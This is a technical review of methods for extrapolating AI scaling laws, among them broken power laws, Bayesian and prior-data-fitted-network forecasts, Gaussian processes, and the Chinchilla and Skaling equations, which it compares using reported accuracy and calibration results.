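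Caballero and colleagues tested how sample size affects extrapolation by fitting UNSL to between 9 and 900 points from sparse parity, a task in which a network must discover which inputs matter. They report accurate extrapolation even from few points. But each point in their main sparse-parity experiments averages more than 100 training runs, so nine points of that kind represent over 900 runs. A developer with nine single runs of a large language model would have much noisier data. On the same task, UNSL also predicted results when more than one variable was at ten times the fitted scale.

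### Two power laws added together

The sum of two power laws is a more restrained alternative. It is a broken power law in disguise, as a little algebra shows. If p is larger than q,

A·x^(−p) + B·x^(−q) = A·x^(−p)·(1 + (B/A)·x^(p−q))

The exponent starts near p and ends near q, so the sum can only flatten with scale. The break's width f is fixed at 1/(p − q), which makes the change extremely gradual when the exponents are close. With exponents of 0.3 and 0.1, going from 10% to 90% of the change takes an increase in scale by a factor of 81^5, or about 3.5 billion. Including a floor, the sum has five constants, compared with six for a general one-break curve. It cannot fit a sharp bend, whether the bend is real or caused by a noisy run.

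*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* used this form to compare optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. The researchers trained models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted a separate sum for each optimizer, all with the same floor. They found that AdamW, the standard choice, needed up to 1.4 times as much compute as their new optimizer to reach the same loss, and that the new optimizer's advantage grew with model size.

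This comparison stays within the range of the trained models, so it depends less on the functional form than a forecast would. The shared floor is still an important assumption. When Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer versions, giving each its own floor reversed the predicted ranking at large scale.

### Simpler forms in later work

*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) fitted a one-break version of the broken power law to language-model loss over the course of training. To get stable results, the researchers set the floor to zero, fitted the curve on log-log axes and estimated the starting values instead of searching a grid. The fitted constants then had standard deviations of about 1%. But a zero floor removes the feature that makes the broken power law's tail differ from a spline's, which matters a lot for extrapolation but little for describing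 a finished run.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, chose a curve without explicit breaks. Their models, with 22 million to 8 billion parameters, predict how a robot's surroundings will change when it moves. They related the prediction error L to training compute with the equation

L = E + A·C^(α − γ·ln C)

The logarithm of the excess loss is ln A + α·ln C − γ·(ln C)², a quadratic in log compute. A two-term fractional polynomial with the repeated power 0 has the same form, but it is fitted to the loss rather than to the log excess loss. This scaling law has four constants, two fewer than a broken power law with one break, and Zholus and colleagues could use it to predict the error at compute well beyond the fitted range.

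Changing the outcome variable makes the forecast beyond the data safer than in the numerical example, where a quadratic in log compute predicted rising loss. If γ is positive, the excess loss shrinks ever faster beyond the data and the forecast approaches E without crossing it. If γ is negative, the forecast still turns upward eventually.

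## Bayesian forecasts scored for calibration

The broken power law comparisons scored single predicted values. A developer deciding whether to pay for a much larger run also needs to know how far off the prediction might be. Bayesian methods forecast a probability distribution for the loss, and a few researchers have tested such forecasts on AI scaling data.

### From one curve to many

A best-fitting curve assigns no probability to any other outcome, so it has no interval to check for coverage. Forecasters often add one with the bootstrap, refitting the same equation to resampled runs. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) explains why this interval is too narrow. It measures only the variation in the fitted curve, which shrinks as the number of runs grows, and leaves out the noise in the new run and any systematic error from a wrong equation.

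Curves that fit the same runs well can also give very different forecasts. Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' equation to four published ladders by the standard method, then searched for other constants that fitted the runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute, the most extreme curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Part of this difference comes from imperfect optimisation, because the standard fits had errors 2 to 180% above the minimum.

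Such a range does not indicate which curves are more likely. A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over curves before seeing the runs. Bayes' rule then multiplies each curve's prior probability by the probability of the observed losses under that curve. The result, after rescaling, is the posterior. The forecast averages over all the curves:

p(y* | data) = ∫ p(y* | θ)·p(θ | data) dθ

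Here θ stands for the constants of a curve and y* for the loss at the target. Two curves that fit equally well and were equally plausible beforehand both contribute to the forecast, so any difference between their predictions widens it.

In the five-run numerical example, with random errors of 0.01 in each loss, the saturating power law's forecast at C = 1,000,000 had a standard error of about 0.02, mostly because the floor E was uncertain. A prior for E centred on the true value of 2, with a standard deviation of 0.02, reduces the standard error to about 0.009. But an equally confident prior centred on 2.1 moves the forecast up by 0.035, about four times its stated standard error. A prior therefore improves calibration only if it is roughly right or suitably vague.

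### Sampling the constants of a chosen form

The plain power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so its posterior has an exact formula. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) fits a power law in model size and data to five small runs to decide which changes to a recommendation model are worth testing at full size. With no prior information, the forecast of the logarithm of the loss is a Student t distribution with two degrees of freedom (five runs minus three constants). Its 90% interval extends 2.9 standard errors on either side, compared with 1.6 for a normal distribution.

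They accept a change if the forecast gives it at least a 90% chance of lowering the loss by more than 1%. In tests of more than 40 changes, the probability generally rose towards 100% for changes that helped and fell towards zero for those that hurt. The largest small run used about a quarter of the full compute, so the extrapolation was short. Correct decisions also do not prove that the intervals are calibrated, since a change with a large effect is easy to classify. The formula covers only uncertainty about the curve, so real runs, which have their own noise, would fall outside the interval more often. The interval also assumes the power law, which failed for one small language model when Chen and colleagues added film genres to its training data.

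The saturating power law has no such formula, so forecasters use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) to draw many sets of constants from the posterior. At each step, the computer proposes a small change to the current constants. It accepts every change that makes them more probable and some that make them less probable. Over a long run, it visits each region of possible constants in proportion to that region's posterior probability. Each set of constants visited gives one forecast, and together these forecasts form the predictive distribution.

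MCMC accounts for uncertainty about the constants but not about the functional form. If every sampled curve is a saturating power law, the forecast assigns almost no probability to a rising loss, whatever the prior on the constants.

### A network trained on invented curves

A prior-data fitted network can average over many shapes at once. It is a transformer that learns to forecast from millions of invented examples. The researchers draw a random curve from their prior, add noise and cut it in two. The network receives the first part and outputs a probability distribution for each point in the second. Training maximises

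average of log q(y* | x*, observed points)

where q is the probability density that the network gives to the true value. The true posterior forecast scores best on this measure, so a large enough network with enough training approaches it. The researchers need only a program that generates curves, with no formula for how probable each one is. Once trained, the network forecasts a new curve in a single pass.

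*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* introduced such a network for scaling laws, called NSL-PFN. Its prior has three families of curve:

- curves that fall without a break
- curves that fall throughout, with one to three breaks
- curves that fall, rise and fall again

Each falling segment follows M3 or M4, two of the equations from the vision and language benchmark. Rising segments are S-shaped. The break points are random, so the network can infer the number of breaks without a separate selection step. Training the network on 1.6 million synthetic curves took about 2.6 hours on one A100 chip.

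### Accuracy on real scaling curves

The researchers tested NSL-PFN on 324 real curves. These included 72 from image tasks and 20 from language tasks in the earlier benchmark, plus 24 from small nanoGPT language models. Another 192 came from ColPret, a much larger collection, and plot language-model loss or perplexity against the number of training tokens. The remaining 16 show double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as the model or data set grows.

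The baselines included M1 to M4 and the broken power law, each fitted both as a single best curve and by MCMC. Another baseline was LC-PFN, an earlier prior-data fitted network trained on general learning curves. The table gives the average RMSLE, with the nanoGPT curves counted among the language tasks.

| Method | Image tasks | Language tasks | ColPret | Double descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating power law (M2) | 0.0823 | 0.0367 | 0.0545 | 0.1140 |
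| M4 | 0.0415 | 0.0249 | 0.0410 | 0.0910 |
| Broken power law | 0.0406 | 0.0223 | 0.0998 | 0.0468 |
| LC-PFN | 0.0428 | 0.0398 | 0.0289 | 0.0706 |
| NSL-PFN | 0.0280 | 0.0194 | 0.0271 | 0.0335 |

The broken power law's ranking reverses between the last two columns. On ColPret, its typical error was about 10%, nearly twice that of the saturating power law and more than twice that of M4. On double descent, its error was less than half that of the saturating power law and about half that of M4. This is probably because double-descent curves change direction, while most language-model loss curves keep falling. On curves that keep falling, extra breaks mainly let the fit follow noise.

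Part of the failure on ColPret may come from how the researchers chose the number of breaks. The code they received did not include this step, and they got no reply when they asked about it, so they tried four procedures of their own. On double descent, the broken power law's error ranged from 0.038 to 0.099 depending on the procedure. ColPret was too large to repeat this comparison. The ColPret figure for the saturating power law also looks slightly better than it should, because it excludes a few fits that failed numerically.

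NSL-PFN had the lowest average error in every column, but not on every kind of task. On the benchmark's five language-model loss curves, its error was 0.13%, compared with 0.10% for the saturating power law and 0.09% for M4. The researchers suggest that these curves are so simple that a prior that includes rising curves is unhelpful. Their experiments support this. When they removed rising curves from the prior, the error on language tasks fell from 0.019 to 0.015, while the error on double descent rose from 0.033 to 0.051.

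### Log-likelihood and calibration error

The researchers also scored the probabilistic methods on log-likelihood and calibration error. They calculated calibration error by averaging the squared gap between stated and actual coverage, so the table shows its square root, in percentage points. Each cell gives the log-likelihood, where higher is better, followed by the calibration error.

| Method | Image tasks | Language tasks | ColPret | Double descent |
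|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating power law, MCMC | 2.29; 30 | 1.64; 44 | 1.84; 33 | −10.84; 49 |
| M4, MCMC | 3.02; 20 | 2.22; 40 | 1.79; 34 | −0.26; 44 |
| Broken power law, MCMC | 2.92; 28 | 2.53; 35 | 2.73; 32 | 1.25; 46 |
| LC-PFN | 2.43; 43 | 1.52; 52 | 2.80; 33 | 1.32; 39 |
| NSL-PFN | 3.33; 23 | 2.77; 34 | 2.79; 25 | 2.57; 29 |

On ColPret, the broken power law gave worse point forecasts than the less flexible saturating power law, but better probabilistic ones. Even with MCMC, its RMSLE was 0.069, compared with 0.053 for the saturating power law. Yet it assigned about 2.4 times as much probability density to the actual values on average. This can happen if a method misses badly on a few curves but forecasts most of them closely and with suitable intervals.

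NSL-PFN had the lowest calibration error everywhere except on the image tasks, where M4's score varied greatly between repeated runs. Its errors of 23 to 34 points still look large, given that intervals that never contained the true value would score about 58. But the absolute figures are hard to interpret. If the researchers calculated the error for each curve and then averaged, as they did with the other scores, even a perfectly calibrated method could score up to 41. This is because all the held-out points on a curve may fall inside or outside the intervals together, so coverage on a single curve is often close to 0 or 100%. The scores are therefore better for comparing methods than for judging whether 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time.

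### Polynomial and spline bases

The same study includes the nearest thing to a direct test of this reference's flexible curves on AI scaling data. In an appendix, the researchers report Bayesian linear regression with several sets of basis functions, including polynomials and splines:

y = w₁·φ₁(x) + … + w₅·φ₅(x) + noise

Each basis has five fixed functions φ, and their weights w have a normal prior centred on zero. This prior discourages large weights, much as a penalised spline does. The posterior has an exact formula. The researchers rescaled the outcomes using the observed points and set the strength of the prior by maximising the probability of those points.

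| Method | Image tasks: RMSLE; log-likelihood | ColPret | Double descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial basis | 3.979; −6.7 | 2.573; −174.4 | 2.420; −408.1 |
| Spline basis | 0.551; −48.6 | 0.241; −64.5 | 0.238; −69.9 |
| Saturating power law, MCMC | 0.078; 2.3 | 0.053; 1.8 | 0.120; −10.8 |
| NSL-PFN | 0.028; 3.3 | 0.027; 2.8 | 0.034; 2.6 |

On the language tasks, the polynomial basis had an RMSLE of 1.311 and the spline basis 0.159. On ColPret, the polynomial forecasts were typically off by a factor of 13 and the spline forecasts by 27%. The spline's error was more than four times the saturating power law's on ColPret and about twice the power law's on double descent, even though the power law has the wrong shape for double descent.

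Their error bars were even worse. A normal forecast gets a log-likelihood of −64 when the true value lies almost 12 standard deviations from its centre. A few extreme cases may account for much of the average, but intervals this wrong would be useless for planning. They resemble the fractional polynomials' intervals in the numerical example, which were also calculated as if a wrong curve were correct.

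These results are evidence against using generic bases by default, but they do not rule out carefully chosen ones. Ordinary polynomials have positive whole-number powers, so their tails grow much faster than those of a fractional polynomial with negative powers or a logarithm. The researchers do not report the spline's degree, knots or tail shape, and they do not describe a log transformation of the outcome. A monotone spline, or a natural spline on log-log axes, could do much better.

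### Breaks the network never had to foresee

NSL-PFN's training included curves with breaks, but the researchers restricted where they cut these curves. If a curve fell throughout, they always cut it after the last break, so the network was never trained to predict a bend from one falling segment into another. If a curve included a rise, they cut it during or after the rise, so the network learned that rising curves eventually turn down but was never trained to predict the rise itself.

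The researchers chose this rule deliberately, arguing that almost anything could follow an unseen break, so training on such cases would produce excessively wide intervals and poor forecasts. The choice is legitimate within the method because it only defines a different prior. But when the observed curve is falling, under that prior, the current trend continues, so NSL-PFN's intervals are conditional on there being no new break. Zhao and Ren's 90% forecast band is conditional on both the power law and a fixed floor.

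A frontier forecast has no such guarantee. Suppose 90% intervals are perfectly calibrated when the trend continues, but a break takes the result outside the interval in one forecast out of five. Actual coverage is then 72%. The benchmark's image and language tasks extrapolate to at most twice the observed data, which leaves few chances for such a break.

A forecast can allow for breaks and still be useful. In the numerical example, a normal forecast might be centred on 2.25 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Moving 10% of the probability to a distribution with the same centre and a standard deviation of 0.15 lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.09 if the trend continues and the loss is exactly 2.25. It raises the log-likelihood by about 13 if the exponent doubles and the loss is 2.13, and by about 72 if progress stops at 2.50. One break like the milder one in 150 forecasts would be enough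 to offset the small reductions in the others.

The 90% interval would widen only from 0.033 to about 0.045 on either side and would still exclude both breaks, while the 99% interval would widen from 0.05 to 0.25. A forecaster worried about breaks should therefore look at the extreme intervals, although these are also the hardest to check when there are few large runs.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a prior over curves that doesn't assume an equation with a fixed number of constants. It treats the curve's values at any set of points as jointly normal, and a function called the kernel sets the correlations between them. Standard kernels make nearby values similar but include no information about scaling. In the NSL-PFN comparison, a version whose kernel included a neural network had an RMSLE of 0.101 on ColPret and 0.143 on double descent. The researchers had to leave out some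 of its predictions because they were negative.

Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, give a Gaussian process more information. They trained 30 nanoGPT models with five widths and six depths, and recorded 11 points on each model's loss curve. Their process assumes that curves are correlated both among models of the same width and across widths, so it can predict the whole curve of a model that nobody has trained. They fitted a plain power law to the lowest losses on the real and predicted curves together, and repeated the procedure ten times. The slopes below are for log loss against log compute, with the spread over the ten repetitions.

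| Share of the full compute used for real curves | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| 21% | −0.043 ± 0.002 |
| 34% | −0.052 ± 0.005 |
| 85% | −0.059 ± 0.006 |
| 100% (all 30 real curves) | −0.056 |

The forecast that used the least compute had the smallest stated spread, but its slope differed from the slope fitted to all the real curves by more than six times that spread. The spread measures how much repeated runs of the method differ, so it doesn't include any error that all ten runs share. At 10^19 FLOPs, inside the fitted range, the two laws predict nearly the same loss, about 2.9, but at 10^23 they predict about 2.0 and 1.7. With 34% of the compute, the slope was within one stated spread of the full result.

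The process's uncertainty was still useful for choosing experiments. Schram and colleagues started with the shallowest model of each width and repeatedly added the curve with the most uncertain prediction. The resulting scaling laws varied less between repetitions than those from randomly chosen curves. Adding the largest models first gave similar accuracy but used more compute.

### Averaging several forms

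Instead of choosing between equations, a forecaster can average them. In Bayesian model averaging, the forecast is

p(y* | data) = Σ P(m | data)·p(y* | data, m)

where m runs over the candidate forms. A form's weight depends on its prior probability and on how well it predicted the observed data on average over its own prior. This penalises flexible forms automatically, because they spread their predictions over many curves that did not occur.

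A prior-data fitted network does this implicitly when its synthetic training curves come from several forms. On the language tasks, the error was 0.026 when training with M3 alone, 0.027 with M4 alone and 0.015 with the mixture. On ColPret, the corresponding errors were 0.035, 0.075 and 0.032. Adding breaks to the mixture raised the log-likelihood on ColPret from 2.23 to 2.74. On double descent, however, M4 alone had a lower error (0.058) than the mixture without breaks (0.071).

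The mixture contained no splines or fractional polynomials. They would be easy to add, since the network needs only sample curves, but the forecaster would still have to decide how their tails behave.

Schram and colleagues forecast the translation quality of a 1.2-billion-parameter model with a Gaussian process and, as a baseline, an equally weighted average of four fitted equations, including a power law and a logarithm. Both methods used the full curves of two smaller models and the first points of the large model's curve, but the Gaussian process had lower errors. Modelling how the curves of different models are related may therefore help more than averaging several equations.

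### Intervals learned from past errors

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from a method's past errors. Bryant and Liu adapt it to extrapolation. They sort the runs by compute, fit the scaling law to the smallest 40% and record its errors on the rest. They repeat this with larger shares of the runs, in steps of five percentage points up to 85%. A 90% interval leaves out the most extreme 5% of these errors on each side.

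The method works with any functional form, including a spline, and it widens the interval for a form that has extrapolated badly. It assumes that the next error will resemble the earlier ones. It also pools errors from short and long extrapolations, so it applies the same percentage margins to a target just beyond the data and to one a hundred times larger. A developer with a dozen runs would also have few independent errors for estimating the extreme 5%.

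*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a network on 144 real training runs instead of synthetic curves. Given the first 20% of a run, the network forecasts benchmark accuracy for the rest. It outputs five quantiles, and training penalises overestimates and underestimates unequally so that, for example, about 90% of results should fall below the 90% quantile. The paper reports that, on runs outside the training set, the interval from the 10% to the 90% quantile contained 77.6% of the results, close to the intended 80%.

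This is the clearest evidence of calibration in these studies, but the forecasts were for the later stages of runs that had already started. The overall figure also combines easy cases, such as new random seeds of familiar models, with harder ones, such as models of up to 12 billion parameters when the training runs included none above one billion, so coverage on the harder cases could be lower.

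## Language-model loss: testing the fixed law and its rivals on larger runs

A fixed law is most likely to work for the loss of language models. In the vision and language benchmark, a saturating power law was accurate to within 0.2% on the loss curves of all five language models. But those tests extrapolated by a factor of two at most, and developers want to forecast runs hundreds of times larger than their experiments. They also have to choose a model size and an amount of data, so they usually fit an equation that includes both.

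### The Chinchilla equation

The standard choice is the equation that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The Chinchilla equation, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, is named after a language model from the same project. Its two power-law terms represent the loss due to limited parameters (N) and limited data (D). Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the equation to the original runs and obtained E = 1.82, A = 478, B = 2,144, α = 0.347 and β = 0.367. With these constants, a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens has a predicted loss of 1.82 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 2.54. Increasing both tenfold takes 100 times the compute and lowers the predicted loss to 1.82 + 0.16 + 0.15 = 2.13.

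If a developer always divides compute in the best way, the equation becomes a saturating power law. Compute is about 6ND, so a 1% increase in N costs as much as a 1% increase in D. At the best division, both increases must lower the loss by the same amount, which means that α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β. The two terms then stay in a constant proportion as compute grows, and

L = E + K·C^(−γ), where γ = α·β/(α + β)

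With the constants above, γ is about 0.18. The best model size grows as C^0.51 and the best amount of data as C^0.49, so the two should grow about equally.

Most researchers fit the equation with Hoffmann and colleagues' procedure. For each run they take the residual r, which is the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the actual loss. They then choose the constants that minimise the average Huber loss, which is

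r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ·(|r| − δ/2) otherwise

with δ = 0.001. Ordinary least squares would use r²/2 everywhere. The Huber loss grows only in proportion to the error once a prediction misses by more than about 0.1%. A run that misses by 2% therefore counts about a tenth as much as it would under least squares, which stops a few badly tuned runs from determining the curve.

No formula gives the best constants, so an optimiser has to improve them step by step, and it can get stuck at a set that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. The usual remedy is to run the optimiser from many starting points and keep the best result. The original grid has 4,500 starting points, combining five values of log E, six each of log A and log B, and five each of α and β.

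This procedure can go wrong. Mlodozeniec and Frei recount that Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the Chinchilla data in 2024 and found that the original paper's constants fitted the reconstructed runs poorly. The optimiser had also stopped too early during the bootstrap, which made the confidence intervals implausibly narrow.

### Forecasts that came true

OpenAI's 2023 forecast of GPT-4's final loss is probably the best-known success. The company fitted a saturating power law in compute to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the final loss fell very close to the curve. A broken power law later reproduced the same data point, but the forecast had not needed its extra constants. In 2024, other researchers trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used runs with 300 times less compute to predict the loss of a compute-optimal model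 and of one trained on far more data than usual.

A more recent forecast is stronger evidence because the developers registered it before they had the result. Marin, an open language-model development project, trained a series of increasingly large models called Delphi. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one of these models, a scaling law fitted to the smaller runs predicted the final loss of the largest to within 0.2%. The largest run used 10^23 FLOPs, 300 times as many as the runs used for the forecast, and produced a model with 25 billion parameters.

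*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) tested a shorter extrapolation with a less conventional method, adding parameters to the model during training. A run with eight times the largest compute used in the fit grew the model from 5 billion to 7.4 billion parameters. Its loss was on the predicted curve or slightly below it.

The same fit implies that the method saves more compute at larger scales. Ordinary training would need 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss at 10^20 FLOPs, and 2.7 times as much at 10^25. The 2.7 figure is an extrapolation to more than 8,000 times the compute of the test run. It also depends on the assumption that both training methods have the same irreducible loss. Lourie and colleagues' ranking of two designs depended on the same assumption.

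These successes show that a fixed law can extrapolate accurately by a factor of several hundred or more when the developer keeps the data and training method the same. We can't infer from them how often such forecasts succeed, because failed forecasts are probably harder to publish.

### Fits that agree on the data and disagree beyond it

A forecast can come true even if the same data would have supported a very different one. As the previous section mentioned, Mlodozeniec and Frei found 14-fold to 146-fold differences in compute when they extrapolated such fits to 300 times the largest run. Their four ladders were 123 of the original Chinchilla runs, 133 runs from Meta's Llama 3 project, 81 from Delphi and 149 from Apple researchers.

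If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, these differences correspond to between 1.6 and 3.1 years of growth. Every curve was a Chinchilla equation, so the differences did not come from the choice of functional form. A high irreducible loss with large exponents can fit the runs about as well as a low irreducible loss with small exponents, but its curve levels off much sooner. A spline or fractional polynomial would add uncertainty about the shape, and its extra constants would usually make errors from noise grow faster with distance from the data.

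More starting points usually give a better fit, but not always. On the Llama 3 runs, a grid of 32 starting points gave a better fit than one of 3,125, because the larger grid did not include the smaller grid's points. A forecast for an expensive run can therefore depend on the choice of starting points, a software setting that few people would think to report.

To find out how much of the disagreement comes from poor optimisation, Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a search that proves how close a fit is to the best possible one. It starts by rewriting each power-law term. For model size,

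A/N^α = a·r^s, where a = A/N_min^α, r = e^(−α) and s = log(N/N_min)

Here N_min is the size of the smallest model in the ladder, a is the term's value for that model, and r determines how fast the term shrinks. Because s is never negative within the ladder, raising E, a or r never lowers the predictions. The same is true of the constants in the data term.

The computer can therefore check a whole range of constants, called a box, at once. The lowest and highest corners of the box give the lowest and highest predictions for each run. In the numerical example, the smallest run had a loss of 4. If a box has E between 2.2 and 2.4 and a between 1.9 and 2.1, its curves give losses between 4.1 and 4.5 for that run, so every curve is at least 0.1 too high there. Adding up these minimum errors over all the runs gives a lower limit on the fitting error of any curve in the box.

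If that minimum is worse than the best fit so far, the computer discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box in two and checks each half. The search ends when no remaining box could improve on the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance. A similar search finds the highest and lowest forecasts among all nearly optimal fits.

Proving each bound of the forecast range took under a minute for a saturating power law, which has three constants. The Chinchilla equation has five, and proving its range to the precision needed was beyond the researchers' computing budget. The figures of 14 and 146 therefore come from an ordinary search and are unproven. The true range among fits at least as good as the standard one may be wider than this but not narrower, though a better standard fit would usually narrow it.

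The example used in the proof has ten artificial runs between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOPs, with 2% noise. The true curve is a plain power law whose exponent changes from 0.47 to 0.33 at about 1.7×10^18 FLOPs. Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted a saturating power law to the runs and proved that every fit whose error is within 1% of the lowest predicts a loss between 0.120 and 0.239 at 300 times the largest run's compute.

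Their constants put the true loss there at about 0.045, so the proven range excludes it. The method is guaranteed to find every saturating power law that fits well, but none of them is close to the true curve. Such a curve can represent the slower progress after the break only by adding a floor, while the true loss keeps falling. A linear spline on log-log axes would have the right shape. If the ten runs are evenly spaced in log compute, seven of them lie beyond the break, and a straight line through those seven would predict the target with a standard error of about 3%. But the forecaster would have to know where to put the knot and be right that the curve has no floor.

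### Letting model size and data interact

The Chinchilla equation may also have the wrong form for real models. It adds separate terms for model size and data, so it assumes that the benefit of extra parameters does not depend on how much data the model sees. *Skaling*, by researchers at Meta, tests this assumption on the Farseer grid, a public set of 404 runs of models with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. It fits small polynomials around each run to estimate how the benefit of parameters changes with data. On most of the grid, extra parameters helped more when there was more data. The polynomials were useful for finding this fault in the fixed law, but *Skaling* does not use them to forecast.

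Their replacement, the Skaling law, has one more constant:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

If k is 1, this is the Chinchilla equation. If k is less than 1, extra parameters and extra data reinforce each other. The fitted values of k were between 0.31 and 0.45 on the Farseer grid and on a second grid that the researchers trained themselves.

They compared the Skaling law with the Chinchilla equation and with the Farseer law, which has nine constants and lets the data term's size and exponent vary with model size. They grouped the runs by the ratio of tokens to parameters. At each of 14 ratios, they held out the eight runs with the most compute. They fitted each law to the runs with less compute, and also fitted a separate saturating power law in compute at each ratio. The table gives the average error on the 112 held-out runs.

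| Law | 1.8–7 tokens per parameter | 10–40 | 56–158 | All ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate power law at each ratio | 1.32% | 0.77% | 0.86% | 0.99% |
| Chinchilla equation | 1.52% | 3.47% | 1.94% | 2.34% |
| Farseer law | 0.46% | 1.20% | 0.73% | 0.80% |
| Skaling law | 0.45% | 0.88% | 0.42% | 0.60% |

The Skaling law's overall error was 3.9 times lower than the Chinchilla equation's. But the separate power laws also beat the Chinchilla equation in every group, and they were the most accurate near the compute-optimal ratio. Their margin over the Skaling law near that ratio was small compared with the variation between ratios. A developer who has already settled on a ratio may therefore need only a saturating power law. That law cannot help the developer choose a ratio, though, and fitting all 14 power laws took 42 constants.

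The results are less clear for runs well outside the grids. On seven larger Farseer runs, with up to 25 billion parameters, the average errors were 2.5% for the Chinchilla equation, 2.4% for the Farseer law and 2.3% for the Skaling law, so the choice of equation made little difference. On three larger runs from the researchers' own grid, at about ten times the largest compute used in the fit, the errors were 5.2% for Chinchilla, 4.0% for Farseer and 0.7% for Skaling. Ten runs are too few to say which result is typical.

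The Skaling law's advantage was largest when the researchers fitted the laws only to low-compute runs: small models trained on varying amounts of data, and models of varying size trained on little data. This reduced the compute for the fit by a factor of about ten on the Farseer grid and five on their own grid. On the three larger runs, the Chinchilla equation's error rose to 14.6%, while the Skaling law's was 1.2%. On the seven larger Farseer runs, the Skaling law's error was lower when it was fitted to the low-compute runs alone (1.5%) than to the full grid (2.3%).

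The extra constant also makes the irreducible loss harder to estimate. On the Farseer grid, the estimate was 0.45 with the Chinchilla equation and 0.03 with the Skaling law. *Skaling* warns against concluding that the irreducible loss is almost zero. A smaller k makes the excess loss fall more slowly, and none of the runs is large enough to distinguish a slow decline from a nonzero limit.

The predictions of the Chinchilla equation and the Skaling law diverge as models approach frontier scale. With the paper's average constants for its own grid, both predict a loss of 2.64 for a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the Chinchilla equation predicts 2.18 at 10^22 FLOPs and about 1.89 at 10^25, while the Skaling law predicts 2.09 and about 1.61. The Skaling law's prediction at 10^25 is below the Chinchilla equation's estimated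 floor of 1.75. The three larger runs, at about 10^22 FLOPs, favour the Skaling law, but they cannot show which law will be closer at a thousand times that compute.

The choice of equation also affects the recommended number of training tokens per parameter. On the Farseer grid, the Skaling law implies that the best ratio falls as compute grows, while the Chinchilla equation keeps it nearly constant. At ten times the grid's largest compute, the two recommendations differ by about a factor of ten. Estimates made directly from the slope of the loss agree better with the Skaling law. On the researchers' own grid, however, the Skaling law implies that the best ratio rises with compute, so the fall is not a general rule. On the original Chinchilla runs, k was close to 1 and the two equations were about equally accurate.

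### Richer equations

Bryant and Liu added more to the Chinchilla equation because they wanted a law that also works when developers train repeatedly on the same data:

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

T is the total number of training tokens, including repeats, and D is the number of unique ones. The last term represents overfitting, which gets worse with a larger model or less unique data. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. For example, a model that guesses uniformly among 32,000 possible tokens has a loss of 10.4. The vocabulary determines L₀, so the equation has eight constants to fit.

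They tested it on five published sets of language-model runs, holding out roughly the 10% of runs that used the most compute. The table gives the median error (RMSLE) over 200 refits to resampled data.

| Runs | Chinchilla equation | Chinchilla equation extended for repeated data | Farseer law | Bryant and Liu's equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla runs | 2.3% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
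| Models trained on repeated data | 9.3% | 8.3% | 9.8% | 6.0% |
| Models with up to 640 tokens per parameter | 3.7% | 2.4% | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Replication with Kaplan and colleagues' training schedule | 9.8% | 8.3% | 8.4% | 6.3% |
| Farseer grid | 2.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The richer equation had the lowest error on all five sets, so extra constants do not necessarily make an extrapolation worse. Each of its terms describes a known effect and has a limited tail, unlike the terms of a generic polynomial. A broken power law had much larger errors, of 7 to 13%, but Bryant and Liu gave it only one input, so it could not separate the effects of model size and data.

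The Farseer law's results depend on who fitted it. On the Farseer grid, Bryant and Liu found that its error was about a third of the Chinchilla equation's. *Skaling* found a similar improvement on the 112 expensive runs, but the Farseer law did worse than the Chinchilla equation when the largest models were held out (2.4% error against 1.5%) and when the largest amounts of data were (4.1% against 2.0%). The tests held out different runs, which may explain part of the disagreement. The Meta researchers also suspect that the law's nine constants are hard to fit. They tried several optimisers, including the Farseer project's, without getting much better results.

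Each paper also found that its own new equation was best. A third group, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), did not confirm Bryant and Liu's ranking. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, an equation by Lovelace and colleagues generally fit models trained on repeated data better. That equation adds a different overfitting term to the Chinchilla equation.

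With 100 million unique tokens, that equation oddly predicts that the best achievable loss falls until about 10^18 to 10^19 FLOPs and then rises. This rise represents overfitting, whereas the upturn in the numerical example's two-term fractional polynomial came only from its algebra. Baron and colleagues trace the overfitting to the training method. Earlier researchers had kept settings such as weight decay, which limits overfitting, the same at every scale.

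When Baron and colleagues adjusted these settings to the scale of each run and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models, loss kept falling, to 3.27 at 10^19 FLOPs and below 3.20 at 10^20. The older method never got below 3.35. A scaling law that describes one training method well can therefore be a poor forecast of what developers will achieve, because they change the method when it stops working.

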